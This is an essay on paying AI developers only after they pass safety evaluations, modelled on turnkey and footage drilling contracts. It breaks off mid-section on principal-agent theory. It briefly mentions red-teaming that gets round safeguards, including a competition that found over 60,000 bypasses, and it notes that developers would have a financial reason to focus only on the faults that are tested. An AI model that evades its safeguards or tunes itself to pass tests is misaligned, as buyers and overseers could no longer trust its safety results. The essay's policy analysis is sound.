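# Paying AI developers only after safety evaluations are passed: what drilling contracts teach and where the comparison fails

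## What would it mean to pay an AI developer the way some drillers are paid?

Under some drilling contracts, an oil company pays the driller only when the well reaches an agreed depth and the oil company accepts the work. If the well never reaches that depth, the driller may get nothing. A contract term that makes a payment due only when a stated condition is met is a payment gate. AI buyers could use a similar term, with a passed safety test in place of the agreed depth, so that the developer's payment would depend on the result. How well the idea transfers depends on the details of both industries, starting with who hires whom to drill a well.

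### Three ways to pay for a well

Major oil companies mostly do not drill their own wells, according to *Drilling Contracts*, a page from Penn State's introductory petroleum engineering course. The company that owns the right to drill, called the operator, hires a specialist drilling contractor to supply the rig and crew. *Onshore Drilling Contracts*, by the American lawyers Brown and Flanagan (2004), describes three main types of contract between them, which differ mostly in how the contractor is paid and who carries the risk. The International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC), the contractors' trade body, publishes a standard form for each. Brown and Flanagan warn that these forms favour the contractor and that experienced parties almost always amend them.

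Under a day-rate contract, also called daywork, the operator pays the contractor a fixed sum for each day, regardless of progress. The operator's engineers design the well, and the operator directs the drilling. Contractors tend to compare the arrangement to renting out a rig with its crew, according to *The Oil Well Drilling Contract* (1983), a legal paper. The operator bears nearly all the risk. Under IADC's *U.S. Daywork Drilling Contract* (2023), it is responsible for the results of the work and for every liability the contractor has not expressly taken on.

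A footage contract sets a price per foot of hole. Under IADC's *US Footage Drilling Contract* (2023), the contractor earns that price only on reaching an agreed depth or other objective. The contractor bears the risk of slow or troublesome drilling down to that point, but is paid by the day for certain tasks along the way and for any drilling below it.

A turnkey contract sets one fixed price for the whole job. The contractor plans and directs the drilling, and under IADC's *Model Turnkey Contract* (2023) it earns the price by reaching the agreed depth and finishing the other work listed in the contract. Payment is due once the operator accepts the work. Acceptance is the buyer's formal agreement that the work meets the contract, and it usually also moves the risk of later loss to the buyer. Until then, the contractor bears almost all the risk of not reaching the depth. Brown and Flanagan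 write that a contractor that does not reach it collects nothing, and that turnkey drilling costs the operator more because the contractor takes on this risk.

In an example with invented figures, an operator wants a 10,000-foot well that should take 20 days. It could pay $25,000 a day for the rig, $60 a foot, or a turnkey price of $1.2 million that also covers materials and services it would otherwise buy separately. If the well takes 30 days, the day-rate bill rises from $500,000 to $750,000, while the footage bill stays at $600,000 and the turnkey bill at $1.2 million. Suppose instead that the contractor loses the hole at 8,000 feet on the thirtieth day. It still collects $750,000 on a day rate, but on a footage or turnkey contract it has not earned the price because it has not reached the agreed depth.

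Drilling rigs are now normally paid a day rate, and only footage and turnkey contracts hold payment back until the well reaches a depth. Patterson-UTI Energy, a Houston contractor that drilled 2,090 American wells in 2025, gives daywork as the basis of payment for its drilling contracts in its annual report for that year, *Form 10-K*. Helmerich & Payne, which had about 24 percent of the US land drilling market in September 2025, describes two types of contract in its *2025 Form 10-K* (2025). One pays a day rate, and the other combines a lower day rate with extra pay for meeting targets, such as the number of days it takes to drill a well. For offshore drilling, *Offshore drilling agreements*, a page in the petroleum engineers' online reference work PetroWiki, includes day rates among the usual contents of a contract. Footage contracts were gaining ground in 1983, which *The Oil Well Drilling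 Contract* attributed to economic conditions in the industry. IADC revised both its footage and its turnkey forms in July 2023, which suggests that some operators still use them.

### Developers, integrators and safety evaluations

An AI developer is a company that trains an AI model and controls its versions, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A model is only one part of a product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 scientists, developers and officials, uses the term "AI system" for one or more models together with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. Often a different company, called an integrator, builds the developer's model into a product or service and sells it to the final buyer. The final buyer then pays the integrator under one contract, and the integrator pays the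 developer under another.

AI companies now charge mainly by subscription or by the token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes), as *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) reports. A price per token is in effect a price for computing. It is the closest thing in AI to a driller's day rate, because the buyer pays while the machine runs, whether or not the output is any good. Integrators, the firms that build on a provider's model, have some reason to want more than computing. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), they bear safety-related costs of their own, so a safer model is worth more to them and the provider can charge them more for access. The paper also considers what a regulator could add through audits, fines or subsidies. Two companies can make payment depend on passing safety evaluations without a regulator, by writing that condition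 into their contract.

The condition in that gate would be a safety evaluation, which is a set of tests of how an AI system behaves or what harm it could help cause. Testers compare the results with a stated threshold, the level at which a result changes what somebody has to do. Safety here covers both accidents and misuse, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes in its glossary. An accident might come from a badly specified goal or an operator's error, while misuse involves a person using the system with the intent to do harm.

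The term "safety evaluation" covers two kinds of test. A test of dangerous capability measures what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance, and some use a version without its trained refusals, which could otherwise hide a dangerous skill. A test of behaviour or safeguards measures what the system does when people use it, such as whether it helps with a crime when asked or encourages someone who is planning self-harm. Safeguards are the technical measures and processes meant to prevent such things, and testers probe them by trying to get round them. In one large competition that the Singapore Consensus cites, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already on the market.

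A model can look alarming on one exercise and reassuring on the other. For example, it may be able to break into a company's network but refuse every request to do so. This matters for payment because some results are easier for a developer to change than others. Cyber skill draws on the same abilities that make a model good at ordinary programming, so a developer will be reluctant to train those abilities away. It can add safeguards instead, and developers' own policies often require extra protection when a model scores high on capability.

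*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes an example from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed TLO, a simulated cyberattack, in 2 of 10 attempts. After its evaluations, OpenAI rated the model "High", introduced deployment safeguards and started a Trusted Access programme. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded Anthropic's Mythos Preview completing TLO in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's safety policy had no threshold for cyber capability, so none of its protocols came into force. The paper proposes a common floor, under which any completion of TLO within a fixed computing budget would call for stronger safeguards. Without such a floor, a buyer who ties payment to "the developer's own threshold" may find that the developer has none for the risk in question.

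### The proposal

A buyer and a developer agree on a price for using a named version of a model in a named application. They also choose a safety evaluation, a passing threshold and an assessor to run the tests. The buyer owes the price, or a stated part of it, only if the results meet the threshold and the buyer accepts them. If the model fails, the developer may change the model or its safeguards and resubmit it at its own expense until a final date. If it still hasn't passed by then, the buyer can end the agreement, and the developer absorbs what it has spent. A final buyer and an integrator can use the same terms, in which case the assessor tests the integrator's finished system.

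To settle whether a developer has passed, the contract has to specify much more than a score. Results can depend heavily on the tools, memory and other software around a model. The Singapore Consensus therefore recommends that evaluation reports document the system version, the test environment, the task, the method used to draw out the model's abilities, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a real risk. Evaluators can record most of this afterwards, but the parties to the contract would have to agree on it beforehand, because a change in almost any item could turn a fail into a pass.

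Suppose a bank orders a customer-service assistant from an integrator for $1 million. An outside testing firm writes 2,000 trial conversations and keeps them secret from the integrator. The assistant fails if it reveals another customer's details or moves money without permission in more than 4 of them. On the first attempt it does so in 11, and the bank pays nothing. The integrator revises the system, and the testing firm writes a new set of conversations. This time the assistant makes these errors in 3 conversations, so the bank accepts it and owes the integrator the $1 million.

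Meanwhile, the integrator has been buying tokens from the developer. Unless their contract has its own gate, the developer has collected its usual fees during the failure, and the integrator has borne the whole cost despite having no control over how the model is trained. A gate at the end of the supply chain affects the developer only if the integrator has the bargaining power to impose the same condition on it.

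A safety gate would also tie payment to a different kind of result than a drilling gate does. Under IADC's turnkey form, the operator is buying a well of a certain depth and other listed work, and the price depends on these. The contractor has a separate duty to keep its well control equipment in good condition and use all reasonable means to prevent fires and blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well). Some AI providers have begun to promote prices that depend on outcomes, and these resemble payment for depth because the customer pays for the result it wanted. *Teaming Up with AI* gives the example of a recruitment service that charges for each candidate it successfully screens and each successful hire. Hardly anyone buys a model for its safety score, so a safety gate would apply the drillers' payment method to something that drilling contracts handle as a separate duty.

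With that adjustment, the parts of the two trades correspond roughly as follows. The last column marks the pairs that are doubtful on closer inspection.

| In drilling | In AI | The match |
|---|---|---|
| The well | A named version of a model | Doubtful |
| The agreed depth | A test score that meets the threshold | Doubtful |
| The operator | The buyer, whether an integrator or a final customer | Fairly close |
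| The drilling contractor | The developer | Fairly close |
| A blowout | Harm when people use the system | Doubtful |

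## What does a turnkey drilling contract make the contractor risk?

The turnkey contract is the riskiest of the three kinds of drilling contract for the contractor. *Some Turnkey Contract Considerations*, a 1989 conference paper by O'Brien and Dobson, traces IADC's model form to a local chapter in Oklahoma and the Texas Panhandle, which adapted it from the footage contract. The current version has blanks for the prices, percentages and limits, and the rest of the text sets out who pays when something goes wrong.

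### Earning the price

The parties can define the agreed depth as a number of feet, a point in a named rock formation, or the depth at which the crew sets a particular length of casing, the steel pipe that lines the hole. If these depths differ, the shallowest counts. At that depth, the contractor measures its drill pipe with a steel tape. The hole must also stay within agreed limits on how far it leans from the vertical. If it strays outside them, the contractor must correct it, if necessary by cementing off part of the hole and redrilling that part.

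The contractor takes the risk that the drilling goes badly, but does not have to find any oil. IADC's form has a blank for a second price, which applies when the contractor reaches the depth and the operator then decides to plug and abandon the well. The operator therefore keeps the risk that there is nothing worth producing.

The contractor also has to finance the job until it is finished. Grey Wolf, a Houston company with 127 land rigs, describes typical turnkey terms in its *Post-Effective Amendment No. 1 to Form S-3 Registration Statement* (2005), under which the contractor receives no progress payments. The contractor has therefore spent its money before it can collect, and the operator might be unable to pay. IADC's *US Offshore Turnkey Drilling Contract* (2023) deals with this by requiring the operator to set aside the full price before work starts, either through a bank's letter of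 credit or in escrow, where a third party holds the money. The contractor can claim payment by presenting documents showing that it has done the work.

### Losing the hole

A contractor can lose a hole because the walls cave in, the drill pipe sticks, or the well blows out. If the damaged hole can't be drilled to the agreed depth, IADC's onshore form allows the contractor to start a new hole at its own cost, as many times as it likes, and still earn the original price. Or it can plug the damaged hole, also at its own cost, and leave without any of the turnkey price. Either way, it bears the loss of its own drill pipe and tools down the hole, which the operator would have to pay for under a day-rate contract.

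The contractor may also abandon a hole that it has not lost. It can stop if it meets a condition that rules out normal drilling and that, in its own judgement, makes the work abnormally difficult or hazardous. The form's examples include shale that swells into the hole and rock that lets the drilling fluid drain away. The contractor forfeits only its payment, and the operator agrees to protect it against claims from others who were relying on the well, for instance under a lease that required one. Offshore, the contractor may abandon the well at any time and for any reason, as long as it leaves the well safe and under control.

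So the contractor agrees to go unpaid if it doesn't deliver a well, but it doesn't promise to deliver one. An operator that needs more certainty can ask for a bond that guarantees completion, which O'Brien and Dobson suggest as an alternative to letting the contractor give up.

GlobalSantaFe's *2006 Form 10-K*, the annual report of an offshore contractor with 59 rigs, states that on a turnkey contract the company has to absorb any cost above the fixed price and generally has no insurance against such overruns. The company had already had significant losses on some turnkey contracts and expected more.

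### What the risk adds to the price

Suppose each attempt at a well costs $10 million and fails one time in five, and the contractor keeps redrilling until it succeeds. On average it will need 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 attempts, at a cost of $12.5 million. If it charges less than that, it will lose money over many wells. A contractor that stops after one failure needs the same minimum price, because it spends $10 million on every well and is paid for only 80 percent of them.

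The extra $2.5 million is not yet a payment for certainty. An operator that hired the same rig by the day and kept trying would also spend $12.5 million on average, but it would not know in advance whether a particular well would cost $10 million or $30 million. What it pays for certainty is whatever the contractor charges above $12.5 million. If the turnkey price is $13.5 million, this risk premium is $1 million, and the contractor's results look like this:

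| Attempt that succeeds | Chance | Cost of drilling | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | $10 million | $3.5 million profit |
| Second | 16% | $20 million | $6.5 million loss |
| Third | 3.2% | $30 million | $16.5 million loss |
| Fourth or later | 0.8% | $40 million or more | $26.5 million loss or worse |

The contractor makes an average of $1 million per well, but one failure loses nearly as much as two good wells earn. With ten such wells, it still has about a 25 percent chance of losing money. With 100 wells, the chance falls to about 4 percent if the failures are unrelated. A small operator that drills one or two wells a year can't spread its losses this way, so it may gain from paying a large contractor to carry the risk.

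The contractor's right to leave matters most when a failure reveals something about the rock. If the first hole shows that each further attempt has only a 50 percent chance of success, another attempt would cost $10 million and earn $13.5 million only if it succeeded. The expected payment is $6.75 million, so the contractor does better to walk away. The operator then owes nothing for the turnkey work, but it has lost time and has no well.

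The premiums operators paid for turnkey contracts seem to have been small, at least in the Gulf of Mexico in the late 1990s. Greenberg (1998), in *Turnkey management allows operators to manage drilling risk*, asked several operators how they chose between accepting a turnkey bid and running the job themselves. Most compared the bid with their own cost estimate for the well. A vice-president at Newfield Exploration had accepted bids $5,000 or $10,000 above the estimate on a $5 million well, a premium of at most 0.2 percent, but would not pay significantly more. His counterpart at Seneca Resources said that the company's own estimate was normally below the turnkey bid, but that trouble on one well could cancel out the savings on several others.

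A premium that small suggests that the risk of failure was not large, unless the operators' estimates already allowed for some trouble or the contractors could drill more cheaply. Both are plausible. An engineer at Pennzoil told Greenberg that a turnkey contractor might be on its twentieth well with the same rig and crew, while an operator starting with a new team would be on its first. The estimates were also unreliable. O'Brien and Dobson write that the industry claimed its estimates were accurate to within 10 percent, but that exploratory wells in unproven areas often cost twice the estimate and sometimes seven or eight times the estimate.

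Some contractors probably charged too little. The Pennzoil engineer recalled a period when several turnkey companies bid aggressively against one another, won the work and "invariably" lost money. By 1998, margins in the United States were about 10 percent or less. In 1997, a turnkey well drilled by the contractor Rowan ran into severe problems and never reached its target, which cut the company's earnings for the quarter by about $20 million. A contractor making a 10 percent margin on $5 million wells would have to drill 40 of them to earn that back.

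### Risks that stay with the operator

A blowout can cost far more than the well itself. While IADC's turnkey terms apply, the contractor is responsible for regaining control of the well, for drilling any relief well, and for the pollution. But the parties set a limit for each accident in the contract, and the operator pays everything above it. The contractor's costs of redrilling or plugging the hole count towards the limit. If the limit were $20 million and a blowout cost $50 million, the operator would pay $30 million. In the offshore form, the limit is the amount of the contractor's well control insurance, so an insurer would pay much of the contractor's share.

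The operator bears the full loss from damage to the oil-bearing rock, and under the onshore form this holds even if the contractor's negligence caused it. Because payment depends on reaching the agreed depth, the contractor risks its own money on getting there, while insurance and the operator cover much of the cost of a disaster.

Other exceptions protect the contractor from losing its pay through somebody else's fault. The contractor earns a day rate for certain work, including any extra work the operator requests and any drilling below the agreed depth. If the operator's delay or faulty equipment damages the hole, the contractor also repairs it at a day rate. If the hole is beyond repair, the operator pays for all the contractor's time since the start of the job, plus an agreed percentage of its expenses. The operator can then ask for a replacement hole on the original turnkey terms, and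 pays to move the rig there.

Rock conditions can trigger an exception. Crews pump a heavy fluid called drilling mud into the well, and its weight holds back the pressure of the oil, gas and water underground. A sudden need for much heavier mud usually means that the pressure is higher than anyone expected. If that need exceeds limits the parties set in advance, the onshore contractor is paid a day rate until it has the problem under control. The offshore contractor alone judges whether the well needs mud above the limit, and if so it may stop drilling and still collect most of the turnkey price. The formula in IADC's offshore form deducts no more than 33 percent for the undrilled part of the well, before some smaller adjustments. The same formula applies if the contractor has to end the job because it runs into massive salt or basement rock, the hard rock beneath the layers that usually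 hold oil.

The operator may also stop the work at any time, but it must compensate the contractor. Otherwise, it could stop a 10,000-foot well at 9,900 feet, owe nothing, and hire another rig to finish. If the operator stops after work has begun, the onshore form requires it to pay a day rate for the time the contractor has spent, agreed percentages of the contractor's other costs, and a fixed sum. If it cancels before the start, it pays a share of the contractor's expenses and a fixed sum.

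These exceptions make the gate fairer, but they also create arguments about which terms applied when the damage happened. O'Brien and Dobson warn against switching a job from turnkey to daywork and back. The operator is responsible for the hole during the daywork, and if it is damaged then, the contractor may be unable to resume the turnkey job. They recommend a fixed price for each extra task, such as testing what fluids the rock contains, so that the contractor stays responsible throughout.

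They see similar trouble when the operator supplies part of the equipment. In one request for bids, the operator was to buy the casing and cement, while the contractor was to bear all the risk of installing them. If the casing had failed, the contractor might have had to redrill the well at its own expense. Under IADC's form, by contrast, the contractor must check the operator's materials for visible defects but is not liable for losses those materials cause.

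### What acceptance ends

When the crew has finished the turnkey work, the contractor records the date and hour in its daily drilling report. The operator has 24 hours from receiving that notice to object in writing. If it doesn't, that is conclusive proof that it accepted the work. The short deadline is manageable because the operator can keep a representative on site throughout the job to inspect the work and watch tests. The operator may not unreasonably withhold approval of work done by the industry's customary methods. Under the offshore form, which has no acceptance step, the price is due a set time after the contractor finishes the work and sends its invoice.

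Once the operator has accepted the well, the contractor is not liable for defects in the finished work and gives no warranty of good workmanship. If the cement around the casing starts to leak a month later, the operator pays for the repair. Under the offshore form, the contractor is also not responsible for blowouts that happen after the handover.

These terms give the contractor more reason to avoid faults that the operator can find by the deadline than to avoid other faults. A fixed price makes this problem worse, because the contractor keeps whatever it saves. According to a column in Hart Energy, turnkey drillers once had a reputation for a "slam it down, any old way" approach. The columnist thought this reputation was probably undeserved, and argued that modern turnkey companies profit from efficiency and know they are judged by their last well. Faults found after acceptance can still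 hurt a contractor that wants repeat business, but the harm is to its reputation and doesn't come from the contract.

The operator protects itself mainly by deciding beforehand what it will check. O'Brien and Dobson imagined a turnkey contract only a few lines long: the contractor drills a hole of a given size to a given depth, takes the listed measurements, bears unlimited responsibility until then, and is paid within ten days. They expected this to produce the cheapest holes and the fewest lawsuits, but also "quite a few unusable holes". Each further requirement makes an unusable hole less likely, but raises the price and makes the operator more responsible for how the contractor does the work.

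It helps that a drilling job is short and has a clear end. Greenberg describes a badly troubled turnkey well off Mexico, and even that one occupied its rig for only about 225 days. The parties can check with a tape whether the contractor has reached the agreed depth, and the rig then moves to another site while the operator takes control of the well. The contractor can do little to affect the well after that, so it is reasonable for its responsibility to end. An AI developer may keep changing its model long after the first payment. If a buyer copied the drillers' acceptance clause, then only a day after the developer reported the work complete, the buyer would take on the risk of every fault its tests had missed.

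## Why are most wells drilled on day rates instead?

Turnkey contracts had existed for more than 40 years when Sparling (1995), in *Drilling responding to changes in management philosophy*, described their growing share of the work in the Gulf of Mexico, but that share was still small. In 1997, after further growth, contractors drilled 136 turnkey wells in the US part of the Gulf, according to Greenberg. Applied Drilling Technology (ADTI) drilled 101 of them, about 10 percent of all the wells in the Gulf that year, so turnkey wells made up roughly 13 percent. Turnkey contracts were even rarer in Norway, where operators used only day rates, according to Sund and Bratvold's *Integrated Operations* (2008). When a group of suppliers later offered turnkey terms for Norway's Pil & Bue field, a University of Stavanger thesis, *Turnkey contracts in production drilling*, described the format as unique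 in the country's waters.

### Who buys turnkey wells

Corts's *Turnkey Contracts as a Response to Incentive Problems* (2000) is the best-known study of this question, and Osmundsen summarises it in *Innovation in the Supply and Procurement of Rig Services* (2014). In the Gulf of Mexico, the buyers of turnkey wells were mainly small companies with limited experience and weak finances. They used turnkey contracts mostly for exploration wells in shallow water, which contractors drilled from jack-ups, rigs that stand on the seabed.

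As its title suggests, Corts's paper treats the turnkey contract as an answer to weak incentives. A contractor on a day rate earns nothing extra by hurrying, and a small oil company has few engineers who would notice if it worked slowly. But a small company also can't easily absorb the loss from a bad well, so it might want a fixed price even if every contractor worked hard. The pattern fits both explanations. The operators who spoke to Greenberg mostly gave the second, and several added that they were short of staff or rigs. *Empirical methods for comparing governance structure*, a University of Texas thesis, used regressions to compare turnkey wells in the Gulf with wells that operators managed themselves. Its results support the view that the choice depends on transaction costs, meaning the cost of negotiating, supervising and enforcing a deal.

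Large operators have less need of the contract because they drill many wells and employ their own drilling engineers. Many contractors don't want it either. Osmundsen writes that contractors are normally unable or unwilling to take on the extra risk, and that they complain that small oil companies won't pay for all the responsibility those companies want to hand over. In some British cases, the two sides had to renegotiate because the contractor could not bear the risk it had accepted, so the operator still carried some of the risk it thought it had transferred.

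Contractors also have reason to be wary because the buyer usually knows more about the rock than they do. Kellogg (2009) notes in *Learning by Drilling* that oil companies have seismic images and the records of earlier wells, and design their own wells for that reason. A vice-president at CXY Energy told Greenberg that most of the wells his company considered for turnkey were ones it thought more likely to give trouble. Contractors that can see the danger will charge for it, so a contractor that can't will tend to win the wells that lose money.

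Osmundsen describes a similar danger for Aker Exploration, a Norwegian company that offered to pay the whole cost of drilling in return for a share of any field it found. Oil companies could keep their best prospects and offer Aker a share only in the worst.

### Who controls the progress of a well

Norwegian operators once paid for rigs by the metre. In *Collaboration in Norway's offshore sector*, Osmundsen suggests that they stopped mainly because the rig contractor has little control over the number of metres drilled. Many service companies also affect how fast the well advances. If the company that cements the casing turns up late, the rig has to wait. The operator also plans the path of the well, and contractors bid before that plan is available.

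Norwegian operators generally pay service companies, which work on the same wells, by the metre while they are drilling and a standby rate otherwise. Osmundsen argues that this is because these companies have more direct influence on the speed of drilling, and because their equipment wears out as they drill, so their costs rise with the distance. He concludes that, in general, an incentive works only if it depends on something the supplier can control.

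Sund and Bratvold found a case where that rule was broken. They interviewed 27 people at a large Norwegian operator and its suppliers, including one supplier that earned a bonus for finishing wells early. Most of that supplier's employees thought the arrangement worked well. The rest pointed to another company on the same job, which earned a day rate and had no target for finishing early. When that company made a mistake, the supplier lost part of its bonus.

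Some contracts divide the risk of delay by cause. *New type of drilling contract minimizes well costs by guaranteeing performance*, a 1988 article from the contractor Western Oceanic, describes one in which the operator bears the risk of geology, location and weather, and the contractor bears only the risk of its own drilling performance. This is fairer to the contractor, but someone has to decide whether a slow week was due to hard rock or a poor crew.

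The turnkey contract avoids most of these disputes by putting the contractor in charge of the plan and the other suppliers, which is a serious drawback for an operator that wants to direct the work. Osmundsen found that some oil companies see drilling as one of their main jobs and want full control of it. They also worry that if they hand over too much of their expertise, they will come to depend on one contractor and have to accept its terms.

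### Changing the plan

Operators learn about a reservoir as they drill into it. Osmundsen writes that this new information often makes it worth changing the plan so that the well drains more oil, and that the gain can far outweigh any saving on drilling.

Suppose an operator is having a 10,000-foot well drilled, and measurements at 9,000 feet show that the oil lies east of where the plan put it. If the operator is paying a day rate, it can order a change of direction and pay for the extra days. Under a turnkey contract, it has to negotiate a new price with the only contractor that already has a rig over the hole, and that contractor can ask for much more than the change will cost.

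Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, modelled this problem based on private construction. The buyer can pay for a thorough design before work starts, which makes later changes less likely, or save that money and risk an expensive renegotiation. A fixed price gives the builder a stronger reason to keep costs down but makes changes harder to agree. A thorough design costs more when the project is complex, so in the model, cost-plus contracts, under which the buyer pays the builder's costs and a fee, suit complex projects better. A day rate works in much the same way.

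Changes can also undermine a contract that stays in force. If the operator keeps adjusting the target, the contractor learns that the target is negotiable. A contractor that misses the target can blame the operator's changes, and Osmundsen thinks it can usually collect the bonus anyway.

Sparling, who was vice-president of engineering at the turnkey contractor Triton, saw the difficulty of changing a turnkey job as an advantage. He said the industry generally accepted that changes of plan caused a disproportionate share of cost overruns, and that turnkey contracts discouraged such changes. The parties could still price optional extras beforehand. Sparling had a commercial interest in saying this, but his point is fair where operators change their minds too easily. Options priced in advance help less when drilling reveals conditions nobody anticipated.

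Evidence from other industries suggests that the timing of the fixed price matters. De Wardt (2014), in *Dayrate business model not built to drive innovation, value delivery*, reports comparisons of large industrial projects. In the most successful arrangement, the buyer reimbursed the costs of engineering and procurement, then paid a separate firm a lump sum for construction. The builder therefore quoted its price after the design had been worked out. This arrangement did better than paying one firm a lump sum for everything. De Wardt, a drilling consultant, leaves open how far this applies to wells, where the operator may still be learning about the rock when the drilling is nearly finished.

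### The pull of the next contract

A day rate can reward a contractor for being slow. In one contract that Sund and Bratvold describe, the supplier earned $30,000 a day and expected to take 50 days, with a bonus of $7,000 for each day it saved. If it finished in 47 days, it would collect a $21,000 bonus but give up $90,000 in day rates. It would come out $21,000 ahead if it had another job waiting at the same rate, but $69,000 behind if it had no other work, apart from whatever it saved on running costs.

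So a contractor's willingness to hurry depends heavily on what work it expects next. Osmundsen makes the same point about Norwegian rigs: a contractor may hurry if it expects a higher rate on its next contract, and slow down if it expects a lower rate or no work. Operators strengthen the motive to hurry by considering a contractor's past drilling efficiency and the share of time its rigs were in working order when they award new work. They also consider its expertise, finances and approach to safety. None of this has to appear in the current contract's payment terms.

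An operator can judge a crew by its record only if it can tell poor work from bad luck. On a day-rate well, the operator's representative on the rig, known as the company man, can see how hard the crew is working. Kellogg reports from interviews that oil companies in Texas knew the reputations of individual rigs well, and that the best crews could charge a higher day rate. A company that buys an AI model usually has nobody watching the developer train it, so it knows less about the effort behind a poor result. For that reason, a payment gate might be more useful in AI than on a rig.

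Corts and Singh (2004), in *The Effect of Repeated Interaction on Contract Choice*, tested whether repeat business takes the place of a fixed price. In theory, it could make fixed prices either less or more common. A driller that expects more work from an operator has a reason to behave well without a fixed price, but two companies that know each other well can also write a detailed fixed-price contract more cheaply. Corts and Singh found that the more often an oil and gas company dealt with an offshore driller, the less likely it was to choose a fixed price. The effect on behaviour therefore seems to have been stronger than the effect on the cost of writing contracts.

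This pattern may instead arise because operators give their most awkward wells to drillers they know, and such wells might go on day rates whoever drilled them. Corts and Singh addressed this possibility with instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on outside factors which affect who works with whom but have no direct effect on the type of contract. With this method, the result became stronger. Kellogg notes that his own data on nearly 20,000 onshore Texas wells drilled between 1991 and 2005 support their conclusions.

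Kellogg's main finding helps explain why contractors can expect repeat work. A rig that worked with only one oil company improved more than twice as much, on average, as a rig that often changed customers. For the average well, the experience the two companies had gained together raised drilling productivity by 3.8 percent and saved about $9,700. An operator that dropped a familiar rig would lose this benefit, so it had a reason to keep hiring the same one, even though most contracts covered a single well.

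Future work is still an unreliable reward. Osmundsen warns that contractors can't always trust a hint of another job, because operators want to keep several bidders in competition. European competition rules also limit how far an operator in Norway can favour one contractor. De Wardt argues that the day rate has held back performance across the industry, because the companies that own the rigs also operate them and prefer steady, long-term income. He adds that if a contractor's poor work delays a well, the operator can do little except end the contract.

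### When rigs stand idle

The terms also depend on which side needs the other more. *The drilling contract*, a 1983 conference paper from the contractor FWA Drilling, warned that contracts tend to reflect the state of the market, and that as a result they often fail to match the contractor's incentives to what the operator wants. According to the paper, choosing the wrong contract is a particular danger when there are too many rigs.

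Rowan began drilling turnkey wells offshore in 1992, mainly to keep its own rigs busy while demand was weak. It drilled 68 in four years. Diamond Offshore started in 1993 for the same reason and drilled 28. When demand recovered in 1996, both companies gave up most or all of their turnkey work, and Transocean left the American turnkey market the following year. Transocean's director of investor relations told Greenberg that day-rate business was so strong that it was probably best to concentrate on that.

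The same recovery pushed some operators toward turnkey contracts. ADTI and Triton, the two main turnkey companies, had about 20 jack-ups on charter between them, and operators who couldn't find a rig elsewhere bought turnkey wells to get one. Burlington Resources drilled about ten turnkey wells in two years, partly for this reason. The shortage of rigs drove out contractors that had taken the risk only because they needed the work, but it did not by itself end turnkey contracts.

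AI buyers may face the same problem. A developer with more customers than it can serve has little reason to wait for its money. One that is short of customers may agree to almost any test, but it may also be the least able to pay for another round of safety work if its model fails.

### What a depth leaves out

A well can reach its agreed depth on time and still produce poorly. Drilling mud can force fluid and fine particles into the oil-bearing rock and block the pores the oil would flow through. Sparling writes that the first turnkey contracts took no account of this damage because people did not then consider it critical. Shallow fields with excellent flow were fairly plentiful, the price of oil and gas hardly changed, and replacing a well was often better than maintaining it. The people who planned most of the work knew more about maintaining rigs than about reservoirs.

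The omission was reasonable while good wells were cheap to replace, but it became costly once replacing them was expensive, because contractors on the old terms still had no financial reason to protect the rock. Sparling proposed that operators write anything they considered critical into the contract in clear, measurable terms. That works for hole size or mud weight, but it is harder for damage that shows up only as disappointing production months later, when poor rock could also be the cause.

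Osmundsen sees the same conflict in how oil companies judge their own staff. Targets for volume, cost and time are easy to measure, but they can conflict with the goals of high quality and low costs over the life of a field. A drilling manager may refuse to test a promising new tool because any delay will count against that manager's field, while most of the benefit will go to others. In *Drilling contracts and incentives*, Osmundsen, Sørenes and Toft (2008) ask how a stronger focus on drilling efficiency would affect the use of the reservoir.

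A well's depth also doesn't show how safely it was drilled. In *Safety, economic incentives and insurance in the Norwegian petroleum industry*, Osmundsen, Aven and Vinnem (2008) ask whether companies might neglect safety when they strengthen the rewards for production and profit. *Design of drilling contracts* (Osmundsen, Toft and Dragvik, 2006) deals with how drilling contracts in particular affect safety. Sund and Bratvold draw on that paper to argue that sharing risks and rewards with a contractor will probably affect safety too, and that contractors focus more on safety when the risk of an accident is high.

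A turnkey contractor saves money by working quickly, which may tempt it to skip a precaution. But a serious accident can stop it from reaching the agreed depth and getting paid. In Offshore's *Turnkey drilling model bucks decline trend*, a manager at ADTI said that the company fails if its operations aren't safe. That is probably true of a blowout halfway down the hole, but less so of an injury that barely interrupts the drilling or a weak cement job that starts to leak after the operator has accepted the well.

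### When a payment gate works

A payment gate suits a job when the parties can measure the result and define it before the work starts, the seller controls it, and it covers most of what the buyer values.

The exploration wells in Corts's study come fairly close. A tape measures the depth, and the turnkey contractor runs the operation. An exploration well is also meant mainly to show whether a field is worth developing, so a hole that reaches the right rock and allows good measurements gives the operator most of what it wants. A production well has to deliver oil for years. Damage to the reservoir and the freedom to change plans when the rock is not as expected both matter much more in a production well.

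The seller must also be able to survive a failure. In *Optimal Contractual Design for Petroleum Projects*, Osmundsen recommends considering a lump sum when the buyer has specified the project in detail and both sides are financially sound. He suggests reimbursing the contractor's costs instead when the design is at an early stage, the buyer wants to influence the work, and the contractor has limited funds.

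A buyer can use different payment terms for different parts of a job. ADTI sometimes drilled on turnkey terms to a certain depth and then switched to a day rate for the rest of the well. An AI buyer could similarly make one payment conditional on passing evaluations for faults it can define and test for before delivery, and pay by the month or by use for work whose requirements will change. The evaluations would then cover only part of the safety the buyer cares about, and the developer would have a financial reason to prioritize that part.

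## When would a withheld payment make a developer take more care?

A developer decides how much safety work to do, and the buyer usually can't observe that work. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The buyer, or principal, therefore pays the developer, or agent, based on a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model. Applied to a payment gate, the model gives a simple condition for when the gate will work.

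### The smallest payment that rewards care

Suppose careful safety work on a model would cost the developer $7 million. The model has a 90 percent chance of passing the evaluation if the developer does the work and a 20 percent chance if the developer skips it. The buyer sees only whether the model passed, and pays B if it did.

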